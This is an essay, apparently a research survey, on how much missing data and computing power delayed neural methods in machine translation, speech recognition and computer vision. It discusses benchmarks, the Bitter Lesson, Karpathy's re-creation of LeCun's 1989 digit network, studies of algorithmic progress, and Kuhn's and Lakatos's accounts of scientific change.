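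The argument is stronger for methods that start out behind, because a shared test helps a new method most once it is good enough to win. Candide scored below Systran on adequacy in every DARPA test. Under Sears's plan, as Koch and Peterson describe it, the winner of a contest would get the grant. If DARPA had applied that rule strictly to translation, it might have dropped the statistical approach before phrase-based systems existed.

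### Rankings that held up

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, by Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers game them, that their goals are narrow, and that the people who label the data are treated poorly. Hardt adds that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and reused them for years, whereas statisticians would have locked them away. According to the standard theory, this should have ruined the results.

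He replies that the rankings of models held up even though their scores did not. A model's accuracy changes from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, but models that did better on ImageNet generally did better elsewhere. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that they made as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that the progress was real and not just a product of tuning to one test. But the test covered designs that the field had already chosen to develop, so it does not answer the complaint about neglected alternatives.

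Hardt does not expect the same stability for large language models, because a weaker model may have been trained on more text that resembles the test. He suggests giving every model the same extra training for the task before comparing them.

Benchmarks for language models also combine many tasks, so the order of the top models can depend on which other models are entered. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the organisers rank models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models are added, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's places are now first, first and fourth, an average of 2, so B takes the lead with 1.67 even though neither A nor B has changed.

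As models overtake the people who grade them, organisers increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human judgments. But Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

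## How much of the delay was missing computing power and data

A benchmark shows which method is ahead with the computers and data of its day. When LeCun's group had only 30 training photographs per category, convolutional networks were no better than designed features. With ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the networks easily beat them. A method can therefore score badly for years either because it is bad or because it has not yet had enough data or computing power.

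Researchers' attachment to expert knowledge and hand-written rules delayed the winning methods a lot if those methods could have worked decades earlier, but not much if they first needed faster computers and more data.

### Sutton's lesson and Hooker's lottery

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers a general explanation of such histories. Richard Sutton, best known for his work on programs that learn from rewards, thinks that AI researchers keep building their own understanding into their programs, which improves results at first, but then the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets exponentially cheaper, and a general method that can use any amount of it, by searching or by learning, overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton also thinks that building in knowledge does harm, and he calls it "a colossal waste" in speech recognition. In his view, it takes up researchers' time and complicates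 programs in ways that make extra computing harder to use.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and convolution both existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors carried out instructions largely one after another, and a network needs huge numbers of multiplications at once. Graphics processors, developed for video games, can do this. In 2012 Google trained a large network on 16,000 processor cores, and it learned to detect cats in frames from online videos. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors. LeCun also says in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available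 hardware and software tools greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

Sutton argues that cheaper computing was bound to give general methods the advantage eventually, but Hooker argues that the kind of hardware matters and that a different method might have won on different machines.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Brooks pointed out that people designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn what an object looks like separately for each position. People also chose the networks' layouts and labelled their training images. Sutton does mention that modern networks still have convolution built in, so the two disagree mainly about how much such human knowledge matters.

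Sutton's history of speech recognition is also oversimplified. He describes ARPA's contest in the 1970s as a victory of statistical methods over human knowledge. But Harpy, the winner, assigned no probabilities to the steps in its network and relied on hand-written rules for how neighbouring words change each other's sounds. Statistical methods did not clearly win until the late 1980s.

Experiments can partly test the claims in both essays. If Sutton is right, a hand-engineered system should level off when given more resources, while a general method should keep improving. If Hooker is right, an old method that lost should do well on suitable hardware.

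### Old methods with new resources

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained four simple learning methods to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". The training examples did not have to be labelled by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. Researchers normally trained such programs on a million words or less, and Banko and Brill went up to a billion. All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and the gain from more text was larger than the differences between the methods at a million words.

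Banko and Brill also tried combining the methods by majority vote. Voting helped when there was little text, added almost nothing beyond a million words, and made the results worse on the largest collections. Researchers who had spent years on better ways of combining methods might have gained more by collecting text. But this was an easy task, with only two or three possible answers and good clues in the nearby words.

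The result in computer vision was less encouraging. In 2012 Xiangxin Zhu and colleagues tested whether object detectors based on HOG, the edge-direction features of Dalal and Triggs, would keep improving with more photographs. For 11 categories, they collected about ten times as many training examples as the PASCAL competition provided. Their detectors used several templates per category, such as one for the front of a bus and another for its side. Performance levelled off at about ten templates with a hundred examples each.

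Models that shared parts between templates, and could combine them into views missing from the training photographs, did much better with the same HOG features, so HOG itself was not the limit. Zhu and colleagues guessed that the largest future gains would come from better representations and from learning methods that could use large datasets, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition that same year. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is fairly good evidence that ImageNet alone would not have fixed the standard detectors, although it increased the data only tenfold, far less than ImageNet did.

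In speech recognition, Gaussian mixtures needed more than six times as much training speech as a neural network to reach about the same error rate. The speech researcher Roger Moore estimated in 2003 that, at the existing rate of improvement, a recogniser would need 3 to 10 million hours of speech to match a human listener. In 2017, Microsoft's recogniser matched careful professional transcribers on telephone conversations after training on roughly 2,000 hours. That is less than a thousandth of Moore's lower estimate, though the comparison is loose because the two figures concern different kinds of recordings.

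Models that count word sequences have had the most generous test. Google's 2007 language model learned from two trillion words. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues indexed five trillion words and word fragments so that their program could look up sequences of any length. Using only these counts, it correctly predicted the next word or fragment of human-written text 47 percent of the time. Combining it with a neural language model also improved the neural model's predictions. But on its own it was poor at writing text, because it sometimes produced a completely irrelevant word and then continued from there.

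A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, but a text of two trillion words contains at most 2 × 10¹² of them. Almost every possible sequence is therefore new to a program that relies on counting them. Unlike a table of counts, a neural network can apply what it learned from "green house" to "green car".

### Twenty doublings for ten points

Each time Google doubled its text, the translation score rose by around half a BLEU point for news text. In symbols,

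gain = 0.5 × log₂(new amount of text / old amount of text)

An improvement of ten points therefore takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much text (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A system that starts from two trillion words would need about 2 × 10¹⁸. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. If each has 100,000 words, the system would need about 160,000 times as much text as all of them together.

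General web text helped even less, with a gain of about 0.15 points per doubling. At that rate, ten points would take 67 doublings.

Under the same formula, gains are much easier to get when starting with very little data. Going from a million words to a billion takes only ten doublings, and in the 1990s collecting that much text mainly required money and disk space. Missing data is therefore a good explanation for a method's weakness early on, but a poor one once the method has used most of the available text.

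A new method can change how much a system improves with each doubling of its training data. In Koehn and Knowles's comparison of translation systems, the training text grew from 0.4 to 24.1 million words, about six doublings. The phrase-based system gained about 1.4 BLEU points per doubling and the neural one about 4.1. The neural system was far behind on the smallest collection, so a researcher who had only that collection would have seen no reason to continue with the neural system.

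### A 1989 network with modern techniques

Zhu and Liu gave old methods new resources. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy did the reverse. He took LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added later techniques. The network had fewer than 10,000 parameters, and LeCun's group had trained it on 7,291 small greyscale images. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking digits from a later collection.

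Training had taken three days on a 1989 workstation but took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times. Karpathy then added the newer techniques one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As LeCun's group reported in 1989 | 102 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's re-creation | 82 | 4.1% |
| Newer ways of measuring the error and adjusting the weights | 72 | 3.6% |
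| Slightly shifted copies of the training digits | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout, and units that turn negative values into zero | 32 | 1.6% |

Together these changes cut the number of mistakes from 82 to 32, or about 60 percent. Karpathy checked every change on the same test digits, so luck may explain a little of the gain, but not a drop this large. The final version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. LeCun's group could have trained a network for that long, but they didn't know the techniques.

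Faster computers would have helped them find that knowledge, though. Fifty trials of 90 seconds each take 75 minutes, but in 1989 they would have kept a workstation busy for five months. So part of the apparent shortage of ideas was also a shortage of computing power.

Karpathy also tried the newest design, a transformer, in a miniature version with about as many parameters and operations as the original network, but could not get it to match the convolutional one.

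Digits are also a much smaller problem than photographs. The 1989 network performed about 64,000 multiplications per image. Training on an example usually takes about three times as much computing as labelling it, so the three-day run took around 6 × 10¹⁰ multiplications and additions. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for training AlexNet. That is about seven million times as many, and would have taken the 1989 workstation some 60,000 years. No technique in Karpathy's table comes close to making up that difference.

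### Why the shares depend on the order

Karpathy also tried a larger training set, with 50,000 digits instead of 7,291. This gives four error rates.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 techniques | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern techniques | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The error fell by 2.84 percentage points, from 4.09 to 1.25 percent. The data accounts for 1.35 points of that drop (48 percent) if it is added before the techniques, but only 0.34 points (12 percent) if it is added after them. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the data and the techniques remove some of the same mistakes.

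Taking logarithms helps if each ingredient always multiplies the result by the same factor. If better techniques always halve the error, for instance, the logarithm of that factor is the same whether they come first or last. But in Karpathy's experiment the techniques divided the error by 2.6 on the small training set and by 2.2 on the large one. On a logarithmic scale, the data's share is still 34 percent if the data comes first and 20 percent if it comes last.

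In extreme cases, splitting the credit between method and computing power has no useful meaning. Suppose a network and a fast computer are each useless without the other. Nothing improves until both exist, so all the credit would go to whichever arrived second.

A common solution is to average over every possible order, which gives Shapley values. For Karpathy's digits, the average of 48 and 12 percent assigns about 30 percent of the improvement to data. This treats the ingredients evenly, but it does not mean that data alone would have produced 30 percent of the progress.

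### Where the progress after 2012 came from

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this averaging to image classification. Using published ImageNet results, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its year, training computation and number of training images. They counted any improvement associated with the year, rather than with more computation or data, as algorithmic.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that algorithms and computing power were about equally important overall. They attribute 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the 2015 winner's design, to algorithms and 35 percent to computing power. For the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a transformer trained on far more photographs, they attribute 44 percent each to algorithms and computing power and 12 percent to data.

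"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over five years, halving every nine months reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 100. The ends of the interval give factors of about 33,000 and 5, so the rate is very uncertain.

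In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the particular inventions behind such savings in language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer techniques from a small transformer, singly and together, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same quality.

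Most techniques individually saved less than half the computing power. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. The improvements partly overlapped, as in Karpathy's digit experiment.

The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Its predecessor was a type of network called an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and updates a memory. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at the easier of two quality levels and 29 times at the harder one. Extending these trends to the amount of computing that a typical notable model used in 2023 gives 352 times. A second innovation, a better division of computing between larger models and more text, adds a factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows with scale. All the other improvements add a factor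 of 2.6. Multiplied together, the three factors give about 3,360, and

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

so these two innovations account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would change the result a great deal. About a 6.5-fold gain remains unexplained, and better training text may be part of it, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets.

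Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did test them. They combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At the largest scale they tried, better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in the text came from broader collection and better filtering. These results are consistent with Gundlach's because the comparison began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so left out the largest change in model design. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit more from clean text than large ones do, and that many model improvements mainly made larger training runs possible.

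If an innovation's benefit grows with scale, researchers who lack computing power may also fail to notice it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 percent in a small training run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with only small computers might reasonably drop it. Even if someone had thought of the transformer in 1990, nobody could have shown that it was worth using.

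Companies still find large gains that do not come from bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan adds that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable at the time. But he also considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use it for experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning. If researchers find better algorithms by running thousands of experiments, part of the algorithmic progress depends on computing. Estimates that divide progress between computing and algorithms miss this contribution when they count only the final training run.

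The rate since 2023 is also uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, compared with about 3 a year in the earlier study of 2012 to 2023. The newer estimate includes training after the first stage, and it measures progress in matching a level of capability, which is easier than reaching that level first.

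All these decompositions begin in 2012 or later, after neural networks had started to win, so they provide little direct evidence about the decades before. The experiments with old methods and the history of each field are better evidence for that period.

### Which stalls more resources would have ended

More computing power and data would not have made translation by hand-written rules succeed. Bar-Hillel's box in the pen was a problem of missing knowledge, which a faster computer would not have supplied. Computers became thousands of times faster between the ALPAC report and the DARPA tests of the 1990s, but Systran improved largely because its staff kept adding dictionary entries and rules. More parallel text would not have helped either, because rule-based programs could not learn from it.

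The lack of computing power and data did hold back statistical translation. Training IBM's word-alignment models took almost 100 megabytes of memory, while the IBM 7094, a leading scientific computer in ALPAC's time, had about 150 kilobytes. Brown and his colleagues noted in 1993 that when researchers gave up on Weaver's statistical idea, the best computers were comparable to a modern digital watch. Machine-readable parallel text was also scarce. Statistical translation might have come a few years earlier than it did, but it could hardly have come in the 1960s.

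In speech recognition, faster computers would have removed much of the delay after 1975. The mathematics of hidden Markov models was ready, and IBM's program worked, but it took an hour to decode a sentence. Slow machines were not the only cause, since most laboratories learned how to use the models only after the 1980 workshop. The later stall of Gaussian mixtures was different, because more recordings kept improving them, but neural networks made it unnecessary to collect so many.

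Phrase-based translation had reached a similar point by 2007, when Google had already trained it on more text than anyone else could. The neural systems that replaced it needed graphics processors and a lot of parallel text, but also the attention mechanism, which nobody had applied to translation before 2014.

Of the three fields, computer vision is the one where missing computing power and data best explain the delay. The main parts of AlexNet dated from the 1980s, when the computers and photographs needed to train it did not exist. The accuracy of systems using designed features would probably have levelled off even with more photographs. But missing resources do not explain the whole delay. ImageNet's competition began in 2010, and the graphics cards that trained AlexNet went on sale late that year, yet the winner in 2011 still used designed features. The remaining delay of a year or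 two came from the need for dropout, fast code and researchers willing to try a method that most of the field had dismissed.

Sutton is therefore right that hand-designed parts tended to level off and that learning overtook them. But tables of word sequences also levelled off, even though they were general, were learned entirely from data and ran on enormous computers. *The Bitter Lesson* gives no way to tell in advance which learning methods will keep improving. Hooker's explanation fits vision well and statistical translation less well, since IBM's models ran on ordinary workstations. We still don't know whether different hardware would have led to a different method winning, because nobody has built such machines and spent decades developing the rival methods on them.

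## What later systems kept from the displaced work

When neural networks overtook the older methods, some of the earlier problem formulations, data, algorithms, people and institutions carried over. Some of the earlier ideas also returned in learned form.

Later researchers may have used something from the displaced work without needing it. How much an item mattered depends on whether the later solution would have come as soon without it, and whether someone could have made it on purpose with fewer resources. If several people had the same idea independently, losing one of them would have caused little delay. If good systems now work without an item, it is replaceable today, though it may not have been at the time.

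### Predicting the next word

Large language models learn from a task that IBM's speech group used in the 1970s, which is to give a probability to each possible next word. Training lowers a number called the loss, the average of −log P over all the words in the text, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. In the earlier example, a model gave the four words of a sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. With logarithms to base 2,

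loss = (1 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2

perplexity = 2^loss = 4

A company that trains a model on trillions of words is therefore minimising the quantity that IBM used to compare its trigram models.

The task of predicting the next piece of a text is older than speech recognition. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how Claude Shannon, in work published in 1951, tried to predict the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. The approach later fell out of favour, partly because of an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky, which Lee retells in the 2003 essay *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" had probably never occurred, and neither had the same words in reverse. He concluded that any statistical model would rate the two as equally improbable, although only the first is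 grammatical. Lee thinks Chomsky correctly foresaw the main weakness of counting words, which is that even billions of words of text lack many good phrases. Neural networks later reduced this problem by generalising between similar words.

IBM showed that next-word prediction was useful, but someone else would almost certainly have done so if IBM had not. Shannon had already defined the task for reasons unrelated to speech, and perplexity follows from his measure of information in one line of algebra.

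### Parliaments, treebanks and WordNet

The first translation network with attention learned from text that statistical researchers had collected. The WMT contest provided 850 million words of parallel text, including 61 million from the European Parliament and 421 million from the United Nations. For *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) trained on a selection of 348 million words from this text. Speech researchers also use data from the European Parliament. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, list VoxPopuli, a collection of the parliament's recorded speeches, among the datasets that greatly increased the supply of transcribed speech. VoxPopuli is also one of the test sets in the English ranking by Srivastav and colleagues.

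Parliaments publish their debates for legal and political reasons, so most of this material would have existed without any research on translation. Researchers only had to collect it and match the sentences. Where no institution produces such records, people have deliberately created data. Keren and colleagues at Meta paid native speakers through local organisations to record their languages, and released transcribed speech in more than 300 languages, averaging 10 hours each. For many of these languages, it was the first such collection.

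A treebank is a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure, for example that "green" modifies "witch". Opitz, Wein and Schneider note in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2024) that one treebank project, Universal Dependencies, covers more than 150 languages. Syntax-based translation systems relied on parsers trained on treebanks, but large language models do not need the marked structures. In the 2010s researchers often compared neural language models on the Penn Treebank, about a million words of newspaper text, but they used only the words, so almost any other text of that length would have worked as well.

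WordNet contributed more directly, since ImageNet's builders took their categories and synonyms from it. Researchers at Princeton had started WordNet in the 1980s to study how people organise word meanings. It was useful to ImageNet but replaceable. Without it, Fei-Fei Li's group could have taken nouns from an ordinary dictionary and sorted out the synonyms by hand, which would have been tedious but probably much less work than checking millions of photographs. Newer vision models that learn from captions need no fixed list of categories.

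### Beam search, CTC and the mel scale

According to Reddy and his co-authors, Harpy introduced beam search, which was the most widely used search method in speech recognition for decades afterward. Bahdanau and his co-authors used a version of it to choose their network's translations. Their version keeps the best few partial sentences, whereas Harpy kept every path within a fixed distance of the best.

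Suppose a network translating "The green witch arrived" gives *la* a probability of 0.5 as the first word and *llegó* 0.4. A program that always takes the most probable word starts with *la*. But suppose the best second word has a probability of 0.4 after *la* and 0.9 after *llegó*. The two-word beginnings then score 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A program that keeps both first words as candidates finds the more probable beginning.

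Beam search, which keeps only a few good candidates, is a natural solution when there are too many to keep, and IBM's speech group had a different search method for the same purpose. ARPA spent about $15 million on the programme that produced Harpy, and developing beam search alone would have cost far less.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the 2006 method for training a speech network without frame-by-frame labels, builds on earlier work. In *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves starts from the lack of such labels, an obstacle that Bourlard and Morgan described in 1994. CTC adds up the probabilities of every sequence of symbols that gives the right transcript. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the recording, so Graves computed the sum by adapting the recursion that computes the fractional counts in the Baum-Welch algorithm.

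In the earlier example, five sequences produced the word "at" over three frames, with a total probability of 0.574. The recursion reaches the same total without listing them:

| Written so far | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only blanks | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 | |
| "a", ending in *a* | 0.70 | (0.70 + 0.20) × 0.3 = 0.27 | |
| "a", ending in a blank | | 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28 | |
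| "at", ending in *t* | | 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.21 | (0.21 + 0.28 + 0.27) × 0.7 = 0.532 |
| "at", ending in a blank | | | 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042 |

Each entry is the sum of the entries it can follow, multiplied by the network's probability for the new symbol. The last column adds up to 0.574. The Viterbi algorithm is almost the same, but it keeps the largest value instead of the sum and includes the probability of each move between states. *Integrating Source-channel and Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2019) shows that CTC is a hidden Markov model if one ignores the probabilities of the moves and how common each symbol is. The model has two states per symbol, one for the symbol itself and one for the blank.

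CTC is still widely used. In March 2026, 26 of the open models on Srivastav and colleagues' ranking used it. The most accurate of them ranked only 34th, with an average word error rate of 7.40 percent, but it transcribed 2,730 seconds of audio per second, compared with 525 for the leading model. Some systems use CTC for only part of the task. In Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, a language model writes the text and a CTC component works out the timing (*High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion*, 2026).

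End-to-end speech recognition would have come without CTC, because networks that output a transcript one piece at a time do not need it and are now more accurate. But researchers developed those networks for speech almost ten years after CTC, so CTC probably saved some time.

The mel scale, which imitates human hearing, is one of the few designed measurements that survived. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) describes a recogniser that computes 80 mel measurements for each frame, passes them through a single layer and leaves the rest to a language model. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) prefers mel measurements to learned ones because they lose little information and do not depend on a particular network. However, they are bulky, with 80 frames per second of sound, while a second of conversation contains only about four words or word fragments. They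 are also not essential, since Meta's Omnilingual models learn their own measurements from the raw sound wave.

### Ideas that returned in learned form

Bahdanau and his co-authors called the small network that scores each source word an "alignment model". They interpreted its weights as the probabilities that a translated word comes from each source word, which IBM's word-alignment models also estimated. The network calculates these probabilities directly, whereas IBM had to infer them from fractional counts. The network is also more flexible. When the program translates "the man" as *l'homme*, it helps to spread the weight over both words, because the choice of *l'* over *le* or *la* depends on "man".

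IBM's word alignments were probably useful but replaceable in the development of attention, though it is hard to say whether attention would have come as soon without them. The stated motive for attention was that a fixed-length list of numbers cannot hold a long sentence, a problem anyone working on neural translation would have run into. Transformers also use attention within a single language, where there is no translation to align. But the concept of alignment suggested a solution and gave the researchers an easy way to check the attention weights.

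In computer vision, *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) proved that any deformable parts model can be rewritten as a convolutional network. Matching a part's template at every position is a convolution. Finding the part's best position, after subtracting a penalty for moving it, generalizes max pooling, which is the special case where the penalty is zero inside a small block and infinite outside it. Adding up the parts' scores is another convolution, and choosing among several templates for a category means taking the maximum of their scores.

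The rewriting made it possible to replace the HOG features with features that AlexNet had learned. Girshick and colleagues measured the average precision on the 2007 PASCAL photographs:

| Features | Whole-object templates only | With eight movable parts |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | .252 | .337 |
| Learned by AlexNet | .433 | .444 |

The movable parts helped a lot with HOG but added almost nothing to the learned features. Girshick and colleagues suspected that the network's fifth layer already contained detectors for parts, such as a cat's head. So they removed the explicit parts and let each of the layer's responses shift by one position, which raised the score to .452. A network they trained further on the detection task reached .585.

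Convolutional networks did not come from parts models, despite the equivalence between them. Convolution and pooling are about two decades older than the deformable parts model of 2008, and AlexNet's design took nothing from it. The parts-model researchers were right that objects consist of movable parts, but networks learned this independently of their work.

Later systems also kept an older idea from linguistics. In the 1950s Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, or in Firth's words, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Millière traces a line from this idea to networks that learn a list of numbers for each word by predicting its neighbours. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Transformers also start by converting each word or fragment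 into such a list. But the idea of learning about language from word statistics hardly depended on the linguists. Lee points out that it appeared independently in linguistics, in Shannon's information theory, in wartime code-breaking, and in a 1941 attempt by two statisticians to find out who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers.

### People and institutions

Researchers who changed methods took their experience with them, as Girshick did when he moved from parts models to convolutional networks and Edinburgh's translation group did when it switched to neural systems. Saphra and colleagues observe that many lasting careers began in now-forgotten research areas.

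Experienced researchers are hard to replace quickly, but they might have learned as much by working on neural networks from the start as they did from years on phrase tables or edge features.

The institutions that supplied data and ran tests also lasted. Reddy and his co-authors credit NIST, the Linguistic Data Consortium and a European counterpart with creating and distributing speech recordings over many years. WMT began as a contest for statistical translation and now tests large language models. Funders can set up such bodies at any time, as DARPA did in the 1980s, and do not have to fund decades of work on a particular method first.

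### What left little trace

The leading translation systems use neither transfer grammars nor the intermediate languages that groups such as the one in Grenoble designed to represent meaning. A single network can, however, translate between many languages, which was the purpose of those intermediate languages. Speech recognition systems dropped Hearsay-II's cooperating modules and the rules for cutting the signal into labelled segments. In object recognition, visual words and HOG templates went out of use along with most other hand-designed features.

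In 2003 Lee still called the insights of linguists and psychologists "invaluable" for building systems that understand language, and expected a better grasp of its structure to improve language models. Things turned out differently at large scale. Saphra and colleagues judge that syntax and semantics produced "no lasting inventions" in statistical translation, but they do not dismiss all speculative research from that period, since some of it became the basis of neural translation.

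Opitz and colleagues concede that many systems might look much the same if transformers had somehow appeared without linguistics, but they argue that the field would have had worse data, worse tests and no good vocabulary for describing what models do. They cite a study in which only professional translators, not untrained online workers, ranked translation systems correctly. Another study used specially built test sentences to show that most automatic scores hardly penalise a translation that drops a "not". Linguists also know why a speech recogniser with a fixed word list fails on some Canadian languages, which pack so much into a word that new recordings are full of words not on the list.

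These benefits are real, but Opitz and colleagues define linguistics broadly enough to include translation and language teaching, which makes their case easier. None of their examples suggests that large language models would have arrived later without linguistics. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with that of Saphra and colleagues, who asked what remained inside the translation systems.

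### Where old methods are still in use

Some older methods survive because they suit a particular task. Phoneticians often need to know when each sound in a transcribed recording begins and ends, and many use the Montreal Forced Aligner, which still relies on hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. *Tradition or Innovation* (2024) explains that this works well because a hidden Markov model assigns every frame to a state and every state to a speech sound, whereas end-to-end networks learn to produce letters or word fragments and do not need to place them exactly. In *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026), a test on three languages, the aligner beat both older and neural competitors in most comparisons. Its boundaries were off by less than 15 milliseconds on average.

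SIFT found a lasting use in 3D reconstruction. A program that builds a model of a cathedral from tourists' photographs has to find the same carved stone in many pictures, and SIFT does this kind of matching well. COLMAP, a widely used free program for this task, was built around SIFT, although learned methods now compete with it. In language processing, conventional parsers can still analyse very large collections of text with relatively little computation.

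### A verdict for each field

Neural translation would have come just as soon without the hand-written grammars, though Météo and Systran were useful to their customers for decades. The statistical work gave neural researchers parallel text, software for splitting text into words, the BLEU metric and a yearly contest. These were useful, but a well-funded group could probably have produced them all in a few years, because parliaments and the United Nations had already paid for the translations.

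The case that earlier work was necessary is strongest in speech recognition. The networks that cut error rates in 2011 relied on states and frame labels from Gaussian recognisers and ran inside a hidden Markov model. Without that earlier work, the field would have had to wait for end-to-end networks, which overtook Google's conventional system only in 2017, though the delay might have been shorter than six years because more people would have worked on end-to-end methods. Hidden Markov models were close to necessary for the success of 2011, but they are replaceable today. The expert rules for segmenting speech were wasted, but phonetics contributed the mel scale and the modelling of sounds in context.

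In computer vision, the work on designed features and parts models was wasted for object recognition. AlexNet's success in 2012 needed ImageNet or another image dataset of similar size. ImageNet came from the same research community, but Li's group built it on purpose within a few years and could have done so without SIFT or HOG.

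## How sudden the changes were and who made them

In object recognition, the new method took over in about two years. As Dotan and Milli point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), no team entered a deep neural network in ImageNet's competition in 2010 or 2011, one team did in 2012, and by 2014 nearly every entry used one. Translation changed far more slowly. IBM's group presented its statistical method in 1988, and in 2006 human judges still ranked the rule-based Systran among the best programs for some texts.

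The speed matters because researchers can hardly prepare for a method that strangers introduce suddenly, but they can at least follow one that a known minority develops over decades.

### Revolutions or rival programmes

The best-known account of such changes comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most of the time, he thought, scientists share a paradigm, which gives them puzzles to solve and tools for solving them. If someone fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist, not the paradigm. When important puzzles stay unsolved for a long time, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. Even then they keep it until a rival is available, because replacing their tools takes a lot of work. When they do switch, they rebuild the field on new foundations instead of extending the old ones. Kuhn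 also called successive paradigms "incommensurable" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). He meant partly that supporters of different paradigms disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a good solution.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described research programmes competing side by side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, each programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one, and Lakatos thought they were right to. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise.

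Before 2012, convolutional networks did no better than hand-designed features on ordinary photographs, and their supporters blamed the shortage of photographs and computing power. Copernicus's followers were in a similar position. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift during the year, but telescopes weren't good enough to detect the shift until 1838.

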